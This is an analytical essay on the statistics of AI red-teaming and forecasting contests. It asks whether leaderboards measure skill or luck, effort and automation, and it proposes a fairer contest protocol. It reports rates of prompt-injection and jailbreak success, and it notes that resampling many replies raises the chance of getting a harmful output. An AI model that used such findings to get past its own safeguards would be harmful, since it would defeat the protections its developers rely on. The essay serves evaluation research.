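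An organiser can also enter an old model season after season to measure how much its rivals improve. Metaculus's bot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Metaculus considers this weak evidence that the other bots got better, because the model and its instructions had changed slightly and ranks depend on who enters. Outside bot makers could update their systems even during a season, so a single name on the leaderboard may cover several versions of a bot.

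Developers can gather results much faster by testing a bot on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time. But the model may have learned the outcomes in training, or its search engine may return articles published afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Mistakes about the model's training cutoff and wrong dates on search results could have leaked answers. The system also scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before a statistical adjustment to its probabilities that the crowd's forecasts did not receive.

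Even without leaks, the lead was small compared with the variation expected by chance. If the system's and the crowd's forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over 177 questions would be up to 0.0075, four times the lead. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. ForecastBench prevents such leaks when systems enter before the outcomes are known, but not when developers later test a system on ForecastBench's resolved questions.

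### Several entries from one maker

A company can enter several versions of a system and advertise the one that does best. Preseen had two bots in the top ten of Metaculus's spring tournament, and both joined the team that faced the Pros. A company can have good reasons to enter several versions, such as finding out which works best, but each one also gives it another chance to be lucky.

Suppose that a maker enters ten equally good versions. If their luck is independent, the best one gains about 1.5 standard deviations from luck, like the luckiest of any ten contestants. If their luck has a correlation of ρ, this gain shrinks by a factor of

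√(1 − ρ),

because luck that all versions share can't help one beat another. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain is still about 0.49 standard deviations. A maker who wants a high rank could gain more by making the versions disagree, for example by having one lean towards a peace deal and another against it on every related question.

To remove this advantage, an organiser can require each maker to name one entry before the first question opens and rank only that one.

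## What the records of AI red-teaming contests show

AI red-teaming contests produce far more data on each contestant than forecasting tournaments do, because contestants quickly find out whether an attempt has worked and can try again. The published analyses mostly compare models rather than contestants, but they show that contestants' results vary enormously. It is far less clear how much of this variation reflects ability rather than hours spent or choice of targets and tools.

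The largest of these contests, run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, had almost 2,000 participants, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later Gray Swan contest, the one CAISI helped to study. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest against a simulated email assistant. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports the results of ai_gon3_rogu3, a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of records from Crucible, a website where anyone can attack AI systems at any time.

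| Contest | Entrants | Targets | Attempts | Scoring | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and UK AISI | almost 2,000 | 44 behaviours on 22 models | 1.8 million | targets broken, then speed | five people on 924, average at most about 31 |
| Later Gray Swan contest | 464 | 41 scenarios on 13 models | 271,588 | automated judges | a few people contributed a disproportionate share |
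| LLMail-Inject | 839, in teams | 40 levels, then 24 new ones | 461,640 | difficulty and order of solving | can be calculated from public data |
| ai_gon3_rogu3 | 504 registered, 217 solved something | 11 challenges | 2,116 launches | challenges solved | median of 10 among the 217, and 72 solved all 11 |
| Crucible | 1,674 | 30 challenges | 214,271 | challenges solved | 41% solved nothing |

### Five contestants at the maximum

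The five contestants who tied on 924 breaks in the Gray Swan and UK AISI challenge had probably reached the maximum. Gray Swan does not state a maximum, but five people are unlikely to have stopped at the same number by chance. The total also equals 21 × 44, the number of targets if all 44 behaviours were open on 21 of the 22 models.

A ceiling hides differences between the best contestants. Suppose that each attempt has a chance *s* of breaking a target, and that a contestant is willing to make up to *k* attempts at each one. With 924 targets, the expected number of breaks is

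924 × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

| Chance of success per attempt | Breaks with up to 10 attempts per target | Breaks with up to 100 attempts per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 586 |
| 3% | 243 | 880 |
| 6% | 426 | 922 |
| 12% | 667 | 924 |

If contestants get ten attempts per target, one with a 12% chance of success on each attempt expects 241 more breaks than one with a 6% chance. With 100 attempts per target, the difference falls to two. Persistence can make up for a lack of skill. A contestant with a 3% chance who makes up to 200 attempts per target expects 922 breaks, the same as one with a 6% chance who makes up to 100.

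The gap between the leaders and everyone else is clear despite the ceiling. The top ten were about 0.5% of the participants but made at least 14% of the breaks. Luck alone can't explain this, because if everyone had been equally able and had made the same number of attempts, nearly all of them would have finished within about a dozen breaks of the average.

Effort might explain much of the leaders' totals, but Gray Swan's published results do not give the number of attempts each leader made. At the contest's overall rate of one break for every 29 attempts, 924 breaks would take about 27,000 attempts, or nearly 900 a day for 30 days. The leaders must have succeeded more often than average, worked very long hours or automated part of the work.

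The tie-break by speed determined who won $2,000 and who won $1,000. Gray Swan also paid prizes for other achievements, such as being the first to break a particular target. Ranking the same ten people by total prize money gives a different order.

| Place by breaks, then speed | Breaks | Total prize money | Place by total prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 924 | $7,332 | 2 |
| 2 | 924 | $5,914 | 5 |
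| 3 | 924 | $6,740 | 3 |
| 4 | 924 | $9,262 | 1 |
| 5 | 924 | $3,659 | 8 |
| 6 | 910 | $6,436 | 4 |
| 7 | 899 | $2,932 | 9 |
| 8 | 848 | $3,675 | 7 |
| 9 | 843 | $2,555 | 10 |
| 10 | 835 | $5,205 | 6 |

The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.67, but the total includes the prize for finishing in the top ten. Without that prize, the correlation is 0.48, and chance would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 16% of the time. The order of the leaders therefore depended on what the organiser chose to reward. This does not show that the prizes rewarded different abilities, because a low correlation is not surprising among ten people with such similar break counts.

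### One discovery, many breaks

Dziemian and colleagues attribute the uneven contributions in the later Gray Swan contest to a small number of skilled participants. Unequal free time would produce the same pattern. Reusing successful attacks would too, because one idea can work on many targets.

The researchers searched a sample of 2,679 successful attacks for groups of nearly identical ones. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The results of these attacks may be correlated, like those of ten forecasting questions about the same war. If the correlation were 0.5, the 63 attacks would provide about as much information about ability as two independent ones. The contestant may have found the idea through skill, but the number of successful attacks alone can't show whether they would find another idea after developers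 fixed the weakness.

Luck also affects whether a single attack works, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, many failed on the same model they had broken before. This is regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected attacks that had worked once. A contest that gives full credit for one success rewards people who keep trying, because an attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

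The choice of model mattered even more. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least. Most models had between 130 and 160 participants, which suggests that the average participant tried only about four of the 13. The website hid the models' names and listed them in a different random order for each participant, so chance decided which model was selected when a participant started. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it gives some contestants an easier start than others.

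### Skill or spare time in ai_gon3_rogu3

Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that their contest revealed "sharp skill stratification". Of the 217 players they call active, 213 solved the easiest challenge, 133 the second hardest and 74 the hardest.

That decline is mainly evidence about the challenges. Even if all the players were equally able, fewer of them would solve a harder challenge. The success rate on the easiest one is also as high as 98% largely because "active" players are only those who solved at least one challenge. This excludes the other 287 registrants, including any who tried hard and failed.

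The same people succeeding on one challenge after another would be better evidence of stratification. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 73 of the 124 players who solved at least ten challenges solved the final one, compared with one of the other 93. This comparison is partly circular, because the final counts towards the ten. Their figures can be used to remove the overlap: of the 123 players who solved all ten other challenges, 72 also solved the final, compared with two of the remaining 94. The players therefore differed in some consistent way.

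But they may have differed mainly in how much time they had. If all players were equally able, worked from the easiest challenge to the hardest, and needed the same number of hours for each, those with plenty of time would solve all 11, while those with one free evening would solve only a few. Nearly everyone would solve the first challenge, and a minority would solve the last, all of whom had solved the other ten, which is almost exactly what happened.

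The records confirm that many players did not try every challenge. The 217 players and 11 challenges made 2,387 possible pairings, but players launched challenges only 2,116 times, including repeats. They therefore never started at least 271 pairings, about 44% of those they left unsolved. Of the 143 players who did not solve the final, 47 never opened it.

Time is probably only part of the explanation. Another 51 players solved the other ten challenges and opened the final but did not solve it. They had shown ability and persistence, so the final may have required something more, though some may have run out of time. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to compare players who spent similar amounts of time on the same challenges. Bozdemir and colleagues measure effort by launches, but they do not relate each player's solves to the time that player spent.

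Speed in this contest can also be misleading, because it partly reflects when players started. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 68 players solved their first challenge more than a day after the contest opened, and interpret this as a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers. But only 11 players took more than a day after launching their first challenge, and 158 took less than an hour. Most of the apparent divide came from when people started, as the researchers acknowledge when they compare the two measures. A tie-break by speed, like Gray Swan's, can have the same fault if it counts from a fixed opening time. Such a tie-break would matter in this contest too, because the 72 players who solved every challenge have the same score.

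### People who chose to automate

Crucible's users could type their attacks by hand or write programs to send them. Mulla and colleagues found that users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they used automation and in 47.6% of cases where they did not. Each case is one user working on one challenge. The 1,674 users tried about four challenges each, which makes about 6,700 cases, and 347 of these involved automation. Mulla and colleagues report that 5.2% of users automated, but that percentage matches the share of cases.

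With so many cases, the gap of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be luck. But users chose whether to automate, so the gap combines the effect of automation with differences between the users who chose it and those who didn't. Someone who can write a program to attack an AI system probably knows more about such systems than the average visitor, and is probably more determined, since writing the program takes work.

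The researchers' method of identifying automation makes this problem worse. They divided each user's activity into sessions, meaning runs of attempts with no gap longer than five minutes. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They classified the rest using a statistical model, in which the number of attempts was the strongest predictor, and then AI judges. A person who gave up after three attempts would therefore normally count as a failure of the manual method.

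This difference in persistence could account for the entire gap. Mulla and colleagues report that automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. The first figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. If the manual figure is correct, the automated sessions averaged about 72. Across the whole site, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance regardless of who made it and how, the chance of at least one success would be 15% in eight attempts and 77% in 72.

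Automation makes it easier to keep trying, so some of that persistence is a benefit of the method. But the data can't show how well the same determined people would have done by hand.

Differences between the challenges explain only part of the gap between automated and manual success rates. Mulla and colleagues warn that people tend to automate when a challenge is hard, which could distort the comparison. Their results for each challenge allow a rough correction. If manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as automated ones, about 48% would have succeeded, almost the same as the actual figure. This estimate depends heavily on two challenges that nobody solved by hand. Without them, the gap shrinks to about 17 points, so most of the original gap is still due to the method, the people and their persistence.

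A user's overall success rate on Crucible is also a poor measure of ability. Half of the users tried no more than two challenges, and the share of users who solved a challenge ranged from 4% to 95%, depending on the challenge. Two equally able people could easily have very different records because they picked different challenges.

### Experts by their own account

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by identifying skilled people before a contest begins. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at a 24-hour university contest. The contestants used an AI assistant to attack ordinary software rather than attacking AI models, so the results apply only indirectly to AI red-teaming. The contest had 17 challenges, worth 7,700 points in total. Of the 95 contestants, 41 agreed to take part in the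 study and rated their own security expertise beforehand. They also reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI, which the researchers used to measure AI expertise.

People who reported high expertise in both areas generally had the highest individual scores. They rated their expertise in advance, so this is some evidence that lasting differences between people affect scores, but some of the groups are too small to conclude much about particular kinds of expertise.

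Only three people combined high security expertise with low AI expertise, and two of them solved at most one challenge. The 95% interval for that proportion runs from 9% to 99%. The claim that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge rests on the group with low security expertise and high AI expertise. The study's table of participants implies that this group also had three members, yet Tang and colleagues report that 64% of the group achieved intermediate to high scores and that 91% solved several challenges. Neither percentage is possible with three people.

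Experience in earlier contests seems not to have mattered much. Tang and colleagues point out that four of the ten highest scorers were competing for the first time. Since 17 of the 41 participants were first-timers, we would expect about four in the top ten if experience made no difference. But with only ten people, a moderate benefit from experience could easily be missed.

Self-ratings are also a weak measure of skill, because people mean different things by "expertise" and beginners may not know how much they don't know. If the ratings are inaccurate, the gap between the two groups will understate the effect of skill. The gap may also reflect effort, if confident people try harder. Individual scores are less reliable because many contestants worked in teams. The researchers credited whoever submitted a solution and checked the records for teammates' contributions, but they acknowledge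 that they may have missed some.

A contestant's tools can matter as much as their expertise. Tang and colleagues ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help, and the best one scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. In a contest that allows such agents, a high rank may reflect the system a contestant used.

### When judges decide

About 2,200 people took part in a contest with 50-minute sessions at DEF CON in 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. A single session left little time to show skill, and contestants could queue for another, so people with more free time had an advantage. Contestants chose among challenges rated from beginner to expert, and some models had far weaker protections than others.

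Some results depended on who was judging as well as on the contestant's skill. One challenge was to make a model say that one group of people was less valuable than another. A contestant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, and the expert graders disagreed about whether this counted.

Disagreement of this kind lowers reliability. If it adds a variance of *J* to the variances from lasting differences (*T*) and ordinary luck (*E*), reliability becomes

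T / (T + E + J).

If *T* and *E* are equal, reliability is 0.5 without the judges' contribution, *J*. Adding a *J* half as large as *T* lowers reliability to 0.4.

The 2024 DEF CON contest gave judges a larger role. Contestants had to find flaws in a single model that were not already covered by its "model card", a document describing the model's abilities and limits, so judges had to decide whether each flaw was both real and new. CSET (2024) reports that the judges evaluated every submission by hand, and that contestants had to show that a failure was statistically likely and not a one-off. That last requirement reduces luck in the model's responses, but it doesn't help judges agree on what counts as a flaw or how important it is.

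Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single submission, describes in an account for CSET how much he benefited from talking to the organisers. On the second day they added a harder category with larger rewards, and he did not understand what it required until one of them explained it. A judge told him that his entry, which had eight examples, was close to qualifying for a higher reward but needed 20, so he added 12 more. He also had the skill to act on this advice, and he credits his success partly to his knowledge of language models and their risks. But an equally able contestant who spoke to a different organiser, or got a less helpful comment, might not have won.

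### Has anyone competed twice?

The most direct test is whether the same people do well in a second contest. A limited search found no published study that correlates contestants' results across two AI red-teaming contests. The data for such a study may already exist, because the platforms keep records of their users. Dziemian and colleagues also say Gray Swan intends to hold its contest regularly, which could provide more data.

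LLMail-Inject looks like the best opportunity for outside researchers to test for skill. Its first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 with 292 teams, and its second from March to April 2025. Abdelnabi and colleagues have published every submission with its date, its result and an anonymous code for the team. They report that 110 additional teams joined in the second phase, but we can't tell from this how many of the original 292 returned. The codes should make it possible to count them, if returning teams kept the same ones.

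The second phase would be a demanding test of lasting ability, because the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked first-phase attacks and close variations of them. Teams could not succeed just by reusing old attacks. The official scores would need some correction because they reward solving a level before other teams, which favours teams that start early. If 47 teams competed in both phases, a study would have about 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.4 between their scores in the two phases. But the measured correlation would probably be too low if mostly the successful teams returned.

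## How to test for skill in a red-teaming contest

If the same people did well in two red-teaming contests, their success would reflect a lasting advantage, but that advantage could be spare time rather than ability. Organisers can design a contest to distinguish the two, because they control how many attempts people get, which targets they attack and how judges score the results.

### Where chance comes in

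Much of the luck in a red-teaming contest comes from the AI models, whereas in a forecasting tournament most of it comes from how events turn out. The models usually generate each word partly at random, so an attack that succeeds once may fail when the contestant repeats it.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two older Meta models with 100 harmful requests. They varied the settings that control how random the replies are, and collected 49 replies to each request at each setting. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose as the replies became more random. Greater randomness gave many requests that had previously had almost no chance of success a small chance on each try, which adds up over 49 tries.

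The number of targets broken depends on how the chance of success per attempt varies between targets, as well as on its average. Suppose the average is 2%. If every target has that same chance, 100 attempts at each will break about 87% of them. If one target in ten has a 20% chance and the rest have none, 100 attempts at each will break only 10%.

Judges add errors of their own. If they accept a share *t* of real breaks and a share *f* of failures, a contestant with a true success rate of *s* has an expected recorded rate of

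ts + f(1 − s).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that both produce harmful replies half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but the recorded rates of harmful replies are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This is because the judge misses more of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of the second system's harmless ones. Judges' error rates can also depend on the method of attack, so two equally able contestants who use different methods could get different scores.

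Wrongly accepting failed attempts matters most when contestants try many times. If judges accept 1% of failed attempts, a contestant who never achieves a real break still has a 63% chance of getting credit for at least one after 100 attempts.

Targets also differ in difficulty, as the models in the later Gray Swan contest did, so scores depend partly on which targets contestants choose or draw. When someone posts an attack that works, other contestants can use it to get the same breaks, so their scores depend partly on whether they saw the post in time.

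### Twenty attempts or a hundred

Many contests let people try as often as they like. If each attempt at a target has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.98^k,

which is 33% for 20 attempts and 87% for 100. On a set of 40 targets, a contestant who makes 20 attempts at each will break about 13, and one who makes 100 will break about 35. The two have exactly the same skill.

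Researchers who compare methods of attack can make the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one. The researchers collected 392 replies to each request with the new method and picked the most promising, but collected only one reply to each request with the established method. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

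Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted 160 requests 50 times each, at a highly random setting and without any special method. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies was harmful. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier comparison reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

### Four attempts each

Too few attempts cause a different problem. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express a common stereotype about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 failed and 14 ambiguous.

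The overall success rate was 63%. If everyone had that same chance *p* and made *n* attempts, individual success rates would still have a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.63 × 0.37/4) = 0.24.

Among 20 equally able people with four attempts each, about three would succeed every time and about three would succeed at most once.

To estimate how much ability varies, an analyst subtracts this chance variation from the variation in people's actual success rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the actual rates had a standard deviation of 0.30. Variances can be subtracted but standard deviations can't, so the analyst squares both figures first:

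0.30² − 0.24² = 0.090 − 0.058 = 0.032.

This subtracts slightly too much, because using one average rate for everyone overstates the role of chance when abilities differ. Dividing the result by 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 here, corrects this and gives 0.043. The square root, 0.21, is the estimated standard deviation of people's true success rates. The estimated reliability is 0.043/0.090, or 0.47. If the observed rates had a standard deviation of 0.24, the subtraction would leave nothing, however far apart the best and worst contestants were.

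With only 20 people, the estimate is very rough. If all of them were equally able, the standard deviation of their success rates would fall between about 0.17 and 0.31 in 95% of such studies, so even 0.30 would not be clear evidence of skill. If people make different numbers of attempts, the analyst has to calculate the chance variation for each person. The standard deviation due to chance is 0.34 for someone with two attempts and 0.17 for someone with eight.

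One of the 20 participants failed every attempt. If that person made four attempts, this is weak evidence of low ability, because in a group of 20 equally able people, at least one would fail all four about 30% of the time.

A difference too large to be chance might still not come from skill, because participants could choose which chatbot to attack and judged their own results. Kim and colleagues found that people who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have been better attackers, or they may have counted more replies as harmful. How participants judged ambiguous cases could matter a lot, since the overall success rate is 63% if those cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

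### Ten experts and 500 attempts

More attempts per person make each person's success rate more precise, but they reveal less about a group than one might expect. Suppose ten experts make 50 attempts each, and the results of any two attempts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for related forecasting questions applies here too, with people in place of subjects. The 500 attempts carry as much information about experts in general as

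500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 85

independent ones. However many attempts they make, these ten people can never provide more information than 100 independent attempts. Fifty experts with ten attempts each would provide as much as 263.

An analyst who ignores this will often find differences that don't exist. Suppose the ten experts compete against ten equally good non-experts who also make 50 attempts each. If the analyst treats all 1,000 attempts as independent, the two groups will appear to differ significantly about 42% of the time instead of 5%. With an average success rate of 30%, the contest would also seem to have 80% power to detect a gap of about eight percentage points, when the gap would actually have to be about 20 points for the test to have that power.

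The same correlation helps when the aim is to rank the ten experts against each other. If the correlation comes only from differences in ability, 0.1 is the reliability of a single attempt. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 50 attempts per expert raise the reliability to 0.85. The contest could therefore rank these ten people quite well but still give a poor estimate of how experts in general compare with everyone else.

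### The specialist team in RAND's 2024 study

A study by the research organisation RAND had many graders but few teams. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped red teams write better attack plans. In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 12 teams of three people, giving eight teams a language model and the internet, and four the internet alone. Eight experts graded each plan on a nine-point scale.

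The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues say that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Ten times seems too low, because their results imply a standard error of about 0.45. A gap of 0.22 would then need about 16 times as many teams to reach two standard errors, and about 33 times as many for 80% power. More graders would have made each plan's score more precise, but could not have made up for the small number of teams. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study's limitations were too great for its findings to be conclusive.

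Three extra teams had different backgrounds. One had a lot of experience with language models but none in the study's other subject areas. It got the highest score of all 15 teams, 5.24, and the next best team got 5.11. But this team had started and finished late, so only four experts graded its plan. The graders also didn't hold a formal discussion of the plan, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. A similar reduction would have put the team in second place.

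After reviewing the chat records and talking with the team, the researchers thought its experience with language models had probably not helped. They credited its performance largely to careful reading of academic papers, and concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. That may be right, but a single specialist team can't show how specialists in general would do. If all 15 teams had been equally good, each would still have had a 1 in 15 chance of coming first.

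### How instructions change the results

Organisers' instructions can also affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found that the instructions varied widely in length, detail and other respects. They then ran an experiment with an AI attacker instead of people, which let them change the instructions while keeping the attacker the same.

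The researchers started with five sets of instructions that companies and research organisations had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical safety and psychological health) at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific harm. The attacker produced 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried each attack on five target models. This gave 22,500 results, of which 20,812 were usable. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

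| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues estimated all four effects together, with separate terms for the kind of harm, the original instructions and the target model. All four were statistically significant. The kind of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of target. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as a target.

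The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than it looks from the number of attacks, because these features came with the original instructions. Judging from the averages, only two of the five original instructions included examples. Even if both had higher success rates than the other three, that pattern would occur by chance one time in ten.

The researchers assigned the level of detail in the instructions, but clustering could still affect the comparison between levels. Each of the 45 versions produced about 460 usable results. If results from the same version had a correlation of 0.01 beyond what the statistical model accounts for, all 20,812 results would carry as much information as about 3,700 independent ones. The gap between broad and intermediate instructions would then be only about 1.5 standard errors.

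The experiment involved no people, so it can't show how much instructions affect human contestants. Still, an organiser who wants to compare contestants should give them all the same written instructions and publish the answers to any questions they ask, so that nobody benefits from a private explanation, as one prizewinner did at DEF CON in 2024.

### A test protocol

In a contest designed to measure ability, everyone gets the same number of attempts at each target, the same number of hours and the same software. Limiting only the attempts would still favour people who can spend days planning each one. But the time limit should not be too tight. In Kim and colleagues' study, 14 of the 20 participants found 45 minutes too short, and most struggled until their first success. A practice round would keep the contest from mainly measuring how quickly people get started.

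The organiser should run a pilot to find a limit on attempts at which the average contestant breaks about half the targets, so that the best contestants don't all tie at the maximum score.

The organiser also assigns the targets, sorting them by their difficulty in the pilot and then randomly drawing the same number of easy and hard ones for each contestant. Suppose the average contestant breaks 80% of the easy targets and 20% of the hard ones, and contestants' true success rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The table compares the reliability of the resulting scores with that of scores from a simple random draw, which may give some contestants more easy targets than others.

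| Targets per contestant | Reliability with a simple random draw | Reliability with equal numbers of easy and hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 96 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Giving all contestants the same targets would be at least as fair as giving each a different draw, but a leaked solution would then help more of them. The organiser should also ban contestants from discussing the targets until the contest closes.

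Contestants submit one final entry for each target, and the organiser runs it ten more times. The score is the share of these runs that succeed. An attack that works 10% of the time would score about 0.1 and one that works 90% of the time about 0.9, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The original success should not count, because some submitted attacks will have worked only by luck.

Judges see the model's reply and the rule it may have broken, but not who the contestant is or whether the organiser expects that person to do well. Every entry goes through the same grading process. A panel of experts then regrades a random sample of accepted and rejected entries, which gives estimates of *t* and *f*, the shares of real breaks and failures that the judges accept. The analyst can then estimate the true success rate as

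(recorded rate − f) / (t − f).

If judges accept 90% of real breaks and 1% of failed attempts, a recorded success rate of 2.8% implies a true rate of about 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring judges' errors separately for each AI system and each method of attack.

To estimate reliability, the analyst splits each person's targets into two halves and correlates the two halves' scores across contestants. Similar targets should stay in the same half, because otherwise one lucky idea could raise a person's score in both halves and make the correlation too high. When each contestant has 60 targets, as in the table, the expected correlation between halves is 0.67, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.80 for the whole contest. The 95% margin of error on the 0.67 is about 0.11 with 100 contestants and about 0.25 with 20.

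The analyst should also fit a model with a term for each person and each target, like the item response models for forecasting, because some contestants will still have drawn harder targets than others. A version of this model can also correct for unequal numbers of attempts in contests that don't limit them:

ln(−ln(1 − P)) = ln k + a − d,

where P is the chance that a person breaks a target in *k* attempts, *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the target's difficulty. If every attempt has the same chance of success, −ln(1 − P) grows in proportion to *k*. For the contestant with a 33% chance after 20 attempts it is 0.40, and for the one with an 87% chance after 100 attempts it is 2.02, five times as much for five times as many attempts. The model therefore gives them the same ability. It is less accurate if people improve as they go, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

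Before the contest opens, the organiser publishes a list of people expected to do well, preferably based on their results in earlier contests. Suppose these experts' true success rates average ten percentage points higher than other contestants', and each contestant attacks 60 targets. Comparing about 20 experts with 20 others would give 80% power to detect this difference. With 200 others, 11 experts would be enough. More people are needed if some of those on the list are not really experts.

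Even a well-designed contest shows only that participants differed in ability at that time and on those models. Repeating it some months later with new targets would show whether the same people still do best.

### Ranking people and finding flaws

A contest can be useful even if its ranking is pure luck. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a system can fail in a certain way without measuring how often it does. If 100 equally able contestants each have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is an 87% chance that at least one will find it. Whoever finds it may win by luck, but the developer still learns about the flaw and can fix it.

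Kim and colleagues' study also has too few attempts per person to rank the participants. The researchers still identified seven kinds of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, including adding prejudices that the participant had not mentioned.

Several rules that make a ranking fairer also make it harder to find flaws. Unlimited attempts and free discussion help contestants find more flaws and build on each other's ideas. Contestants who choose their own targets can use knowledge the organiser doesn't have. An organiser who mainly wants to find flaws should reward new discoveries, because another break that uses a known weakness adds little.

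A contest gives much weaker evidence that a model has no flaws than that it has some. If 500 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. If ten people made those attempts and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be about 3/85, or 3.5%. Either limit applies only to the kinds of attack that people tried. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that participants weren't told to look for.

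An organiser who wants both a list of flaws and a reliable ranking can hold the contest in two stages. The first stage would have unlimited attempts, open discussion and prizes for new flaws. The second stage would follow the protocol above, with new targets. Results from the first stage could help the organiser judge which kinds of target are hard and decide whom to name as experts before the second stage begins.
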